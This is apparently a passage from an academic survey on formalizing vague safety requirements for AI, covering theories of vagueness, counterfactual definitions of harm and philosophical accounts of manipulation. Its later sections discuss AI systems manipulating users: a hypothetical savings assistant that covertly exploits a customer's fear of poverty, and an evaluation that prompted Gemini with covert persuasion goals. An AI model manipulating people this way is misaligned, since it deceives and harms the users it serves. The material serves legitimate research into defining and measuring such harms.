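Some recent verification research tries to deal with vague wording before the proof begins. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic. Before translating a requirement, the system looks for expressions such as "soon", "later" and "in a moment", sorts the problems it finds into three types, and clarifies the requirement interactively. According to the paper, language models often mistake precise requirements for vague ones and miss wording that is vague. The paper uses "vague" broadly, to include requirements that omit a condition altogether.

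*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a way to find such wording automatically. A language model formalizes the same requirement several times. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas, then checks whether the versions agree. If they don't, the solver returns cases on which they differ, such as a temperature of 33°C, and the language model uses these to rewrite the requirement with an explicit boundary. For "serious loss", one version might set the threshold at £200 and another at £500, and the solver might return a loss of £300.

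This is a good way to discover that a word can be made precise in several ways, but the rewriting then keeps only one. The paper calls the problem ambiguity, but someone who wrote "serious" may never have had an exact amount in mind. In that case, the explicit boundary would be a new decision rather than a clarification.

*FCP* (2026) comes closer to Fine's approach. Its protocol for checking the output of language models can store several formal readings of one requirement. Deterministic code, not a language model, analyses the readings and reports whether each requirement holds, is violated or raises a question. If the readings were the three lines for "serious", an engineer could see whether the software was safe on all of them. A language model would still propose the readings, so any reading it missed would go unchecked.

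Three-valued logic for specifications is much older than these tools. *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (2026) cites two 1991 papers on it by Blikle.

### Theories of vagueness as approaches to AI

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the philosophy of vagueness to AI development as a whole. They argue that different groups of researchers have, without much reflection, adopted different theories of vagueness about what makes a system safe. Each theory comes with a standard for handling values and a favourite kind of feedback:

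| View of vagueness | Standard | Favoured feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a true boundary that we don't know | Metanormativism: rank the options even when unsure which moral theory is right | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism: the world does not support one best way of drawing boundaries | Value pluralism: no single scheme can order all human values | Refusal to accept a system |
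| Semantic indeterminism: a boundary is whatever a community agrees on | Fuzziness: communities draw lines differently | Measuring whether outcomes are equitable |

Dobbe and colleagues think each approach is incomplete. Preference learning works poorly when behaviour is hard to observe or observing it would amount to surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system, but it is unclear whether it can produce a better one. Tools for measuring bias may leave out how people outside computer science understand fairness. The researchers conclude that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness of "safe", and that developers need to give the people affected ways to object throughout a system's life.

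The map usefully describes research communities, but its connections to the philosophical theories are loose. Dobbe and colleagues take epistemicism to imply that more information may help reveal the boundary, which is why they link it to preference learning. Williamson, however, holds that no amount of information available to us would reveal it. The classification also changed between versions. A remark by Mark Zuckerberg about a possible mathematical law of human relationships illustrates semantic indeterminism in the earlier *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but epistemicism in the 2021 version.

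They also use "vagueness" for several different obstacles, as Dalrymple and colleagues do. The 2020 version discusses Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a task. Theories of vagueness could help decide where to set that threshold, but not whether the police should use face recognition at all.

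Even so, Dobbe and colleagues are right that developers need to hear from the people affected. The bank would have to ask customers which lines for "serious loss" belong on its list, including the poorest customers, for whom £150 may be a week's food. It could then measure loss on a different scale, such as a share of the customer's savings, but "a serious share of her savings" would have borderline cases too.

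### When the scale itself is missing

All the theories above assume that somebody has already identified the relevant scale, so they do not help with open texture, where something other than pounds may turn out to matter.

Suppose insurers start using software that infers people's state of mind from their bank transfers. The assistant moves a customer's money in a pattern that this software associates with depression. No insurer has acted on the inference yet, and she has lost no money. People could reasonably disagree about whether she has suffered a loss, and even more about whether it is serious.

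The bank's verifier would not flag her case as uncertain. She has suffered no serious loss on any of the three precisifications. The degree of seriousness is 0, the probability is 0, and her loss is a full £200 below the strictest threshold. Even the three-valued verifier would not return "undetermined", because its designers reserved that answer for losses between £200 and £1,000.

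## Two formal definitions of harm and the choices they leave open

People judge whether a customer has lost money on an investment by comparing what she has with what she put in. For harm in general, the comparison is less obvious, which is why one of the bank's advisers compared the customer's life with how it would have gone without an assistant, and another with how it would have gone if she had gotten the plain table. The baseline is the action or level of welfare they compare against. Papers with formal definitions usually call it the default.

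### The counterfactual comparative account

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. This works well for ordinary injuries. It also explains why a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, even though she is still rich. Theories that define harm as putting someone in a bad state have trouble with that case.

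The account has trouble with preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong.

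It also does not easily distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, though few people would say so.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes a 2012 article by the philosopher Ben Bradley, who found both problems very serious. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. The bank could follow his advice by leaving out the word "harm" and promising that no customer will end up worse off than she would have been with the plain table. That might be a good promise, but somebody would still have to explain why this is the comparison that matters.

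### Expected harm relative to a baseline

Richens and colleagues keep the comparative account but let the user of the definition choose the baseline. They describe a situation with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine the outcome from the action and some background factors, such as a patient's genes. Suppose a patient dies after a treatment. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we work out which background factors fit her death, keep those factors fixed, put the baseline action into the equations and calculate the new outcome. The harm is then:

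```
h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of  P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}
```

Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The baseline action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have produced. U is the person's utility, a number that measures how good a result is for her. The "max" means that only outcomes in which she would have been better off count towards harm. For continuous outcomes, the sum becomes an integral. Averaging h over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm, which people can calculate before anyone acts.

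Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

In their model, three independent factors determine whether a patient recovers. She is robust against the disease with probability 0.5, resistant to Treatment 1 with probability 0.4, and allergic to Treatment 2 with probability 0.2. Without treatment, she recovers if she is robust. With Treatment 1, she recovers if she is robust or not resistant. With Treatment 2, she recovers if she is not allergic.

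If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that the patient dies with it but would have survived under the baseline. With no treatment as the baseline:

```
Treatment 1:  no robust patient dies                          harm = 0
Treatment 2:  robust (0.5) and allergic (0.2) patients die    harm = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
```

This matches the doctors' preference, which recovery rates alone cannot explain.

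### Changing the baseline

Suppose Treatment 1 becomes standard care, so that people start comparing other options with it. Richens and colleagues do not work out this case, but the figures follow from their model:

```
Treatment 2:   allergic (0.2), and would survive with Treatment 1 (0.8)   harm = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
No treatment:  not robust (0.5), and not resistant to Treatment 1 (0.6)   harm = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
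```

Doing the same for Treatment 2 as the baseline gives nine scores in all:

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

The patients and the drugs are the same in every row, but withholding treatment is harmless in the top row and the most harmful option in the other two.

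Richens and colleagues accept this kind of result. If a doctor's guidelines require Treatment 1 and she fails to give it, they compare her inaction with Treatment 1 and conclude that she harmed the patient. If a passing stranger with no duty of care also fails to give it, with the same result, they compare his inaction with no treatment and conclude that he harmed nobody. This seems a sensible way to describe the two cases, but it requires knowing who owes what to whom before applying the formula.

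The scores also depend on the assumption that the three factors are independent. No trial can show what would have happened to the same patient on two different treatments. The patients whom Treatment 2 kills might all have died anyway, or they might all have recovered without it, so from trial data alone, its harm relative to no treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Better medical knowledge might narrow that range, but it would not help anyone choose between the rows of the table.

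### Weighing harm against benefit

Richens and colleagues define expected benefit the same way as harm, and prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the baseline. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both raise expected utility by 0.3, so someone who cares only about expected utility is indifferent between them. To make a system more careful, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse the system should be to causing harm.

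They tried this on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, built from the combined results of clinical trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose will reduce psychiatric symptoms, and the baseline is a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when λ was 0 and 17.3 mg when it was 100. Near the best dose, small gains in effectiveness came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the treatment effect.

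That would be a very good trade if the model were right. But the utility in this example is just the reduction in symptoms, so a side effect would count as harm only if it also made the symptoms worse. Including side effects would require judging how bad they are compared with the symptoms.

Another of their examples resembles the bank example. Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If the assistant maximises the average return, it multiplies by 20, and a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. If it penalises variance, it never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty, because ordinary market swings count against that option too. If it penalises harm relative to leaving the investment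 alone, it makes the clever trade when λ is above about 12 and multiplies by 20 when λ is below that. The definition lets the assistant separate the losses it causes from the losses Alice would have had anyway, but someone still has to choose λ.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, some change in the relation between actions and outcomes would make pursuing it needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains. This is a strong argument for including counterfactuals in an objective. It does not help with choosing a baseline, because the theorem defines "harmful" relative to a baseline already chosen.

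### Which effects to count

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by letting the user count only some of an action's effects. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm is zero. But if we hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, when she took nothing, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so the direct harm is positive.

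In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In a second case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Many people think that Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting, yet the same equations describe both cases, with the variables relabelled. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answers by counting only the direct effect of the robbery but the total effect of the shooting. They conclude that whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer until we say which effects we mean. The equations alone therefore don't determine which effects a program should count.

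### Harm as causing an outcome below a baseline

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern developed a rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They object, among other things, that if an action is used as the baseline, that action can never count as harmful. For example, a doctor may follow the guidelines and give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the doctor does not count as having harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline need not be the recommended action, and that giving no treatment would be a better baseline here.

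Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a level of utility, d, as the baseline instead. Suppose that someone does x, and the outcome is o. Doing x harms a person if there is an alternative x′ for which H1 and H2 hold, and strictly harms her if H3 holds as well:

```
H1   u(o) < d
H2   X = x rather than x′ causes O = o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)
H3   u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have led to
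```

H1 requires the outcome to be worse for the person than the baseline. H2 requires the action to have caused that outcome in place of a better one. H3 requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

H2 uses "causes" in the sense of Halpern's theory of causation, which lets us hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the action. The outcome o′ in H2 can therefore differ from o″ in H3, where we change the action and let everything else follow from that change.

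To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball killed nobody, since he was already dead when it hit him. If we then remove the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the baseline is being alive, it harmed him.

In the golf club example, H2 holds, because Batman's keeping the clubs caused Robin to have none. Whether H1 holds depends on the baseline. If nobody expected Robin to get clubs, the baseline is having none, and Batman did not harm him. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddie, who has received a new set at the start of every season. Then the baseline is plausibly having clubs, which would mean Batman did harm him.

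Leaving a waiter without a tip has the same causal structure. In the United States waiters depend on tips and usually get them, so the baseline could include a tip, in which case a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where waiters do not expect tips, the same behaviour harms nobody.

In the last example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control, but the crash will happen within 8. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, but much less severely than if it had done nothing. Let the utilities be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the stationary car, and let the baseline be 1.

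Suppose the manufacturer has given the car only two options, to steer into the fence or to do nothing. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, then Bob would have been uninjured had it not steered into the fence, so H2 holds. H3 fails, because doing nothing would actually have led to an outcome of 0. The car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him, and that he would have steered around the stationary car. If we add alerting him as a third option, and he is right that he would have avoided the stationary car, H3 also holds and the car strictly harmed him.

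| Case | Baseline | H1 | H2 | H3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack and cannonball | Being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| Golf clubs, Robin as a friend | No clubs | No | Yes | Yes | No harm |
| Golf clubs, Robin as the caddie | Clubs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| No tip, United States | A tip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| No tip, much of Europe | No tip | No | Yes | Yes | No harm |
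| Car with two options | No injury | Yes | Yes | No | Harm, not strict |
| Car with three options | No injury | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |

Richens and colleagues think that holding facts fixed makes the definition count too many acts as harm. They imagine an officer who decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried to save him. Another shoots the soldier because the officer does not try. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so H2 holds and the officer counts as having harmed him. They also describe a thief who takes money from Bob, after which a colleague gives Bob the same amount. Bob ends up no worse off than the baseline, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him.

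Both are good counterexamples, though a different choice of variables or baseline might avoid them. This flexibility is a weakness if people choose the model only after deciding what the answer should be.

### How much harm, and to whom

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend H1 and H2 to measure how much harm an action does. The harm is the gap between the actual utility and either the baseline or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, for the alternative that makes this gap largest:

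```
harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}
```

Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the usual tip is $20, and utility is the tip divided by 100. A customer who has only $5 and leaves $1 causes a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she causes none, because she could not have left more.

When outcomes are uncertain, harm is averaged over the possible cases, and the choice of baseline can then reverse a decision. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely (utility 1) or, with probability p, kills her (utility 0). If the baseline is full health, the drug's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's expected harm is p, so surgery is much less harmful when p is 1%. If she has been stable for years and the baseline is 0.5, the drug does no harm, and surgery is more harmful because its expected harm is 0.5p, or 0.005.

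*Quantifying Harm* adds several more choices. A weighting function can make small probabilities count for more or less than their actual values. A penalty applies if a policy harms some identifiable group much more than average, and someone must list the groups in advance. Harm and benefit can also have different baselines. For example, a birthday present worth $15 to $20 might neither harm nor benefit a child, while a cheaper one would harm her and a more expensive one would benefit her.

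The weighting function shows a conflict between describing people's judgements and guiding a system. Beckers and colleagues use it to explain why people prefer driverless cars that travel at the speed limit, although driving at 80% of the limit would halve the risk of a fatal accident. People treat a one-in-a-million risk as zero. That doesn't mean a safety specification should, because over a billion trips that risk would mean about a thousand deaths. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policy-makers have to consider both how people weigh probabilities and how they should.

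They also calculate new scores for the two treatments, using a cure as the baseline. Treatment 2 now harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died anyway, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die with it but would have survived with Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that people don't usually count failing to give someone the best possible drug as a harm of the drug they were given.

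Beckers and colleagues object in turn that, with no treatment as the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, so withholding treatment would be preferable to Treatment 2. This is not quite fair to Richens and colleagues, who weigh harm against utility. On their rule, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3. But the objection does apply to a verifier that only checks whether expected harm stays below some limit, because with that baseline a medical system that did nothing would always pass.

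### Recent criticism and extensions

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, criticise counterfactual definitions with an invented example about tuberculosis. They rank the possible outcomes from 1, death within a year, to 6, a full cure without side effects:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
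| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would. Weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment would. If doctors switched to a new drug whenever it helped at least as many patients as it harmed, they could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that is worse for most patients than none.

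The version of harm that Sawant and Stensrud criticise counts how many patients do worse but ignores how much worse they do. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* includes the size of the difference. As long as the baseline stays fixed, it gives each treatment a single score, and a ranking based on those scores cannot form a cycle. So the example is mainly a warning against counting only how many patients do worse while changing the baseline after every decision.

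Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than that of standard care. This always gives a consistent ranking, but it cannot distinguish between the two treatments with 80% recovery, and the ranking depends on the utility function. If outcomes 1 to 6 have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed, even though both utility functions rank the six outcomes the same way. Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable utility function can produce any order of the three treatments.

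The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn went further in 2023 and called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers that decisions based on this approach can follow a coherent set of axioms. It adds that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility function to use, because that choice expresses personal preferences, ethical judgements or legal requirements.

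Other researchers have extended the comparative definition but kept the baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to systems that learn to make a series of decisions, and measures the share of people who do worse than they would have under a comparison action and the size of their loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what can be inferred from an AI system's behaviour about its beliefs about harm, with harm again defined relative to a baseline decision.

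### One value for each input

All of these definitions take the disputed part of harm as an input. Someone has to supply a baseline and a utility function, and decide which options and outcomes the model includes. Depending on the definition, they may also have to choose which effects count, how strongly to avoid harm, and which groups need protection.

Richens and colleagues call the explicit choice of comparison "a feature rather than a fault", and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* takes the same view of disagreement about the baseline. One of its examples is a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. After the patient dies, his family compares what happened with what would have happened if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system.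 The definition does not settle the dispute, but it improves on arguing about the word "harm" because it shows both sides that they disagree about the baseline, which a court could then rule on.

It is less helpful to someone who wants a proof before the system acts. A verifier needs one value for each input, or a rule that supplies one. The baseline could vary with the context, as it does for tips, but then somebody has to write a rule for contexts nobody has met yet, which is the same problem Hart described for legislators.

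The bank avoided choosing a single line for "serious loss" by keeping losses below every permissible line. The same method works badly for baselines. If we give each option in the treatment example its highest score under any of the three baselines, withholding treatment scores 0.4 and both treatments score 0.16. No option is harmless under every baseline, and the scores no longer distinguish the two treatments, as the definition was supposed to do. Richens and colleagues mention taking the highest score over all baselines and say that it is undesirable in every example they examine. There is a strictest line for serious loss but no strictest baseline, because a change that makes an action look better against one baseline can make it look worse against another.

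Sometimes people can agree on a baseline. A placebo is a natural comparison for a new drug, and a regulator could require every manufacturer to use it. In other cases, the company that builds the system also writes the model and has an interest in the result. The car in the example did not strictly harm Bob as long as its software had only two options, so the manufacturer could avoid a finding of strict harm by never giving the car the option of alerting him. A regulator who relied on the manufacturer's proof would have to check both the baseline and which options the model left out.

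## Rival accounts of manipulation and what each one counts

The two formal definitions of harm differ on causes and baselines, but both start from the idea that somebody ends up worse off. Accounts of manipulation share no such starting point. Some concern the target's reasoning, some the pressure on her, and others the attitude of whoever influences her.

Accounts of manipulation disagree partly because ordinary examples of it vary. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X rather than Y and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, threaten to sulk, or play on something about Y that frightens her. People call all these tactics manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish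 manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but that doesn't settle whether every influence between the two is manipulation.

### The main accounts and their counterexamples

According to one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, a hidden message saying "Drink Coke" would clearly be manipulation, because it would sell drinks without the customer thinking about it. But none of Irving's tactics works like this, because Tonya can think about the guilt or the nagging before she gives in. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, which is too broad because it would include dressing up for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to people who already know the risks. Counting some appeals to emotion as rational would narrow the definition, but deciding which ones to count raises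 the original question of which influences are manipulative.

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware of it. The definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, and few would notice the effect of the wording. The definition fits guilt trips less well, because they are hard to miss. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but this excludes a teenager who keeps nagging for a new phone, because the parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

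Under Robert Noggle's trickery account, from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* fits this account because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

Supporters of this account disagree about whose ideals matter. Suppose a salesman who is terrified of burglars frightens a customer far more than her risk justifies. Her fear is appropriate by his own standards, so on Noggle's version he has not manipulated her, but he may have if the standard is objective.

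The trickery account also has trouble with open pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark just wants her to eat, and isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

A pressure account easily covers Mark's case. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in 1986, using the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Pure misdirection is a counterexample because it involves no pressure, so most supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

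Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two kinds of influence have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Mark's lunch is a difficult case for this view too, since Carola may correctly judge that a bad meal is better than an injured husband.

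Klenk thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on what manipulators intend and not enough on what they fail to do. In his view, manipulation is negligent influence: a manipulator chooses a method for some purpose other than revealing reasons to the other person. This covers Mark, and also a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that children take the healthy dishes. In Klenk's example of a politician who cares nothing about the environment, she gives voters good arguments for protecting it because she wants their votes. The voters respond reasonably and nobody has tricked them, but Klenk thinks she has manipulated them.

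That last verdict is debatable, because the voters got the same arguments an honest politician would have given them. The account also seems too broad in other cases. People usually wear a suit to an interview because it makes a good impression, not because it reveals a reason to hire them, and few people would call that manipulative.

Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature people associate with manipulation is necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen (2025) calls it a cluster concept. Typical features include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the target, and a case is more or less manipulative depending on how many of these features it has and how strongly. On this view, manipulation has no sharp boundary for a specification to match.

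### The savings assistant under each account

The savings assistant got its customer to save £400 a month by repeatedly mentioning poverty in old age. To apply the accounts, we will also assume that nobody told her how the assistant chooses its messages.

| Account | Question about the assistant | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Does she save more without thinking about it? | No. She considers the messages and agrees to the changes |
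| Any non-rational influence | Does anything besides reasons move her? | Yes. Dread and repetition do some of the work |
| Hidden influence | Is she unaware of how it influences her, and unable to find out easily? | Yes. She sees the messages but not why she gets them |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standard | Does it try to make her more afraid than it thinks she should be? | No, if it has no view about how afraid she should be |
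| Trickery, by an objective standard | Is her fear out of proportion to her risk? | Disputed. The figures are true, but she dwells on them at night |
| Pressure | Does the assistant make it costly for her to refuse? | No, unless the repetition amounts to nagging |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | Does it exploit a weakness she cannot resist? | Yes, if her fear of poverty is such a weakness |
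| Inducing a mistake | Is saving £400 a mistake, or does she do it for a faulty reason? | Disputed. She will retire better off |
| Negligent influence | Did it choose the messages because they might reveal reasons to her? | Yes, it is manipulation. It chose them because they raise her transfers |
| Cluster of features | How many typical features are present? | To a considerable degree, since it secretly exploits a fear and has unwanted effects |

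The accounts also require different evidence. A transcript shows whether the figures were true. The hidden-influence account requires finding out what the customer knows, and Klenk's requires examining how the assistant selects its messages. If a human adviser sent her the same messages because he thought she had underestimated the cost of care, then on Klenk's account he would probably not be manipulating her. So a specification that mentions only the content of the messages cannot express that account.

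### Covertness, intent, harm and wrongness

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. It describes possible definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and gives reasons for and against including each.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system gets in training. Engineers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's decisions to features of its surroundings and to the quantity it optimises. The system has an incentive to control a feature if a path from its decision to its reward passes through that feature. For a savings assistant whose reward depends on transfers, one such path is:

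```
message  →  customer's fear of poverty  →  monthly transfer  →  reward
```

Incentives are the easiest of the four to examine before release, and changing them can prevent a system from learning manipulative behaviour. But an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it, and it is not necessary, because a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance. The diagram also treats the customer's fear as a separate item, though the system may not represent people that way.

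Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A definition without intent would count accidents as manipulation, such as a covert and harmful message that a system sends once while trying things out. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in an AI system.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, even when the manipulator is a person. Marcia Baron thinks that a manipulator only has to aim at getting her way and be reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, whose extravagant presents to neglectful relatives make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about an algorithm that tries versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. One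 possible answer is that the algorithm manipulates users because its designers took too little care to prevent it. This seems a reasonable way to judge the bank, which could have checked why mentions of poverty worked so well.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. The nagging teenager doesn't fit this division, because the parents know what is going on and can still say no. It is also unclear what the person has to be unaware of. She may not know that a system is operating, how its developers trained it, or how it makes decisions, and hardly anyone knows how the systems they use make decisions.

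A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm would be very broad. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and some proposals would count all such intentional influence as manipulation. But including harm requires a judgement about which changes are bad. It also requires a baseline for comparison, as the formal definitions of harm do. To decide whether a recommender system has harmed someone's political views, we might compare them with the views she would have formed using a random feed, a competitor's product or nothing at all.

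Harm also doesn't seem necessary for manipulation to be objectionable. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. She benefits, and he may have been right to do it, but it would have been better if he had found another way.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would avoid these difficulties, but few philosophers do so, partly because some manipulation seems justified. If Tonya were a terrorist who had hidden a bomb, most people would not blame an interrogator for manipulating her into revealing where it was. Cohen goes further, saying that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to get past awkwardness and insecurity. The definition would also be useless to a verifier, because somebody would have to decide whether the influence was wrong before running the check.

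If each of the four axes had a yes-or-no test, a definition could require any one or more of them, which gives 15 possible definitions. The savings assistant chooses messages covertly, and it has an incentive if the bank rewards it for transfers. People can dispute whether it has intent or does harm. Without settling those disputes, we can call it manipulation under only three of the 15 definitions, those that require just an incentive, just covertness, or just those two.

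### How three evaluations define manipulation

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation have to choose a definition, and their results depend on it. The largest of three evaluations published in 2026 is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. It treats this process as harmful in itself and measures it separately from its effects on people.

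To measure the process, they used a language model to look for eight cues in an AI system's messages:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

To measure the effects, the researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to favour a risky fund. In one condition the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues, and in the other they left that instruction out and told it not to deceive people. Participants stated their views before and after, and then decided whether to act on them, for example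 by signing a petition or staking a bonus payment on their investment choice.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, and 8.8% did when it was not. Both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs and getting them to sign a petition, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, although that analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. In finance, both versions again did better than the cards, and the version told to use manipulative cues was better than the other at strengthening beliefs. The effects were weakest in health, where the version without those instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

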